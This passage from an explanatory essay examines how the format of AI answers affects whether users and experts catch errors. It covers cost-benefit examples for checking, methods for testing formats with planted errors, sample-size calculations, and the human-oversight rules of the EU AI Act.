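The company that chooses the format may not bear the loss from a wrong answer, which gives it a reason to overvalue speed. Courts can shift some of that loss to the company. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

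### Four kinds of task

A single answer suits a low-stakes fact, such as the year a film came out. If 2% of answers are wrong and a 30-second check costs 12.5p and exposes 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about £8. A link beneath the answer takes up little room and helps the occasional user who needs the date for a printed programme or a legal document.

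If bad advice on a contested health question, such as one about melatonin, would spoil £200 worth of holiday, the traveller should probably check it, and the more useful decision is how. Assume that 5% of answers are wrong and that the traveller's time is worth 25p a minute. Reading a second web page for a minute might expose half of the errors, for an average net gain of £4.75. Talking to a pharmacist for ten minutes might expose 90%, for an average net gain of £6.50. If the loss were only £50, the web page would be the better check and the pharmacist wouldn't be worth the time.

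The screen should make disagreement easy to see. A ranked list does this only if its extracts include the pages' conclusions and enough of the pages are right. An AI summary could work if it described what the best evidence found and where studies conflicted, with each source beside the claim it supports. If the summary gave this evidence before any instruction about dose, the traveller could also compare the evidence with other pages. Nobody has tested this exact layout, but in the election experiments, labels showing which side each result supported reduced the effect of a biased ranking.

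Checking an answer is harder for someone whose hands are busy. A driver who asks a question aloud may have to pull over to check the answer, so most drivers will accept it unchecked. If a check takes five minutes, it costs £1.25 instead of 12.5p, and is worthwhile only if a wrong answer would lose the driver about £78 or more, rather than about £8.

When a driver asks a voice assistant for a shop's closing time, one short spoken reply is reasonable. For a question about mixing medicines, the assistant could say that the answer needs checking and send the sources to the driver's phone. If the decision can wait until the driver has parked, the sources are easy to check then. If it can't, the driver needs to talk to a person, such as a pharmacist on the phone.

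**An expert's diagnosis.** Suppose an AI's diagnosis has a 3% chance of being wrong, the doctor's check would catch half of its errors, and an error would do £10,000 of harm. The rule would justify spending up to £150 on a check, or 75 minutes of the doctor's time at £2 a minute. No clinic could spare that much time for every patient. The cost of checking has to include the value of what the doctor could have done for other patients in that time. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

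A good arrangement would probably have the doctor diagnose first, as the clinicians who examined ear images did. The AI could then show one diagnosis when it is confident and has a good record on similar cases. When it is uncertain, it could show a short list with the symptom or test result that would distinguish the options. This follows the pattern in the photograph experiments, though doctors may respond differently.

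### Testing a format before using it

These recommendations are based on experiments with different questions, models and people. A designer can get better evidence by planting errors in answers shown in each format under consideration and measuring how often users catch them.

To compare a chat reply with a ranked list, the designer would randomly assign people to one or the other and base both on the same set of web pages. In some cases, the reply would repeat a false claim from one page, and the list would show that page first. In the others, both would lead with a correct page. People would then make a decision using their usual sources. The designer should report the detection rate and false alarm rate for each format, and show separately whether people doubted the answer and whether they checked it.

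The number of participants depends on the difference the designer wants to be able to detect. For two detection rates p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the sample-size formula, 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding a real one. The test needs about 93 people per group, each judging one wrong answer, to tell a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%, and nearly 390 per group to tell 50% from 60%. The study must also include right answers, shown either to additional people or to the same people who judge the wrong ones.

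Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people the test needs, but not proportionally, because some people check everything and others check nothing. If each person judged four wrong answers and the correlation between one person's results were 0.3, the test would need about 45 people per group, compared with 23 if the results were uncorrelated.

Realistic errors are hard to find. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions from a public collection that both competing models had answered badly, but newer models could already answer most of them, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves. The right answer to one of the six, about which country has the most forest per person, changed soon after the experiment ended.

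Rules for excluding participants can also distort the result. Yazan's team removed people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. Some of them were probably trying to get paid quickly, but people who accept every answer without looking are also the most overreliant users a product has. Testers should report results with and without these participants.

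A test of formats in which half the answers are wrong may make people unusually wary, but if only 3% are wrong, each person has to judge about 33 answers on average to see one error. A designer could start with the shorter test, with more errors, to eliminate bad formats, then try the best ones at a realistic error rate. Participants should learn afterwards which answers were false, especially if the questions were about health.

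Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has suggested something similar for workplaces. Its guidance *Human review* lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option for organizations that use people to review automated decisions. In these exercises, the organization gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that their input is meaningful.

### What European law requires

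Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and mentions automation bias by name. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, particularly if the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

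The European Commission's *Article 6* describes two groups of high-risk AI systems. The first is AI products, and AI safety components of products, that fall under listed EU product laws and need an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. The second is systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. An ordinary search engine or chatbot that answers the traveller's question about melatonin generally belongs to neither group.

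A system with a listed use can escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A company could measure a system's influence by planting wrong recommendations. If reviewers accept most of them, it would be hard to argue that the system has no material influence.

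Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

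Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the law requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough to help people catch errors. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. The law also requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention testing people with planted errors. A provider could still use such a test to show that its oversight works.

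The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer caught 60% of wrong identifications and their misses were unrelated, the pair would catch 84%. But both reviewers see the same match from the same system, so they may well miss the same errors. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would catch 72%.
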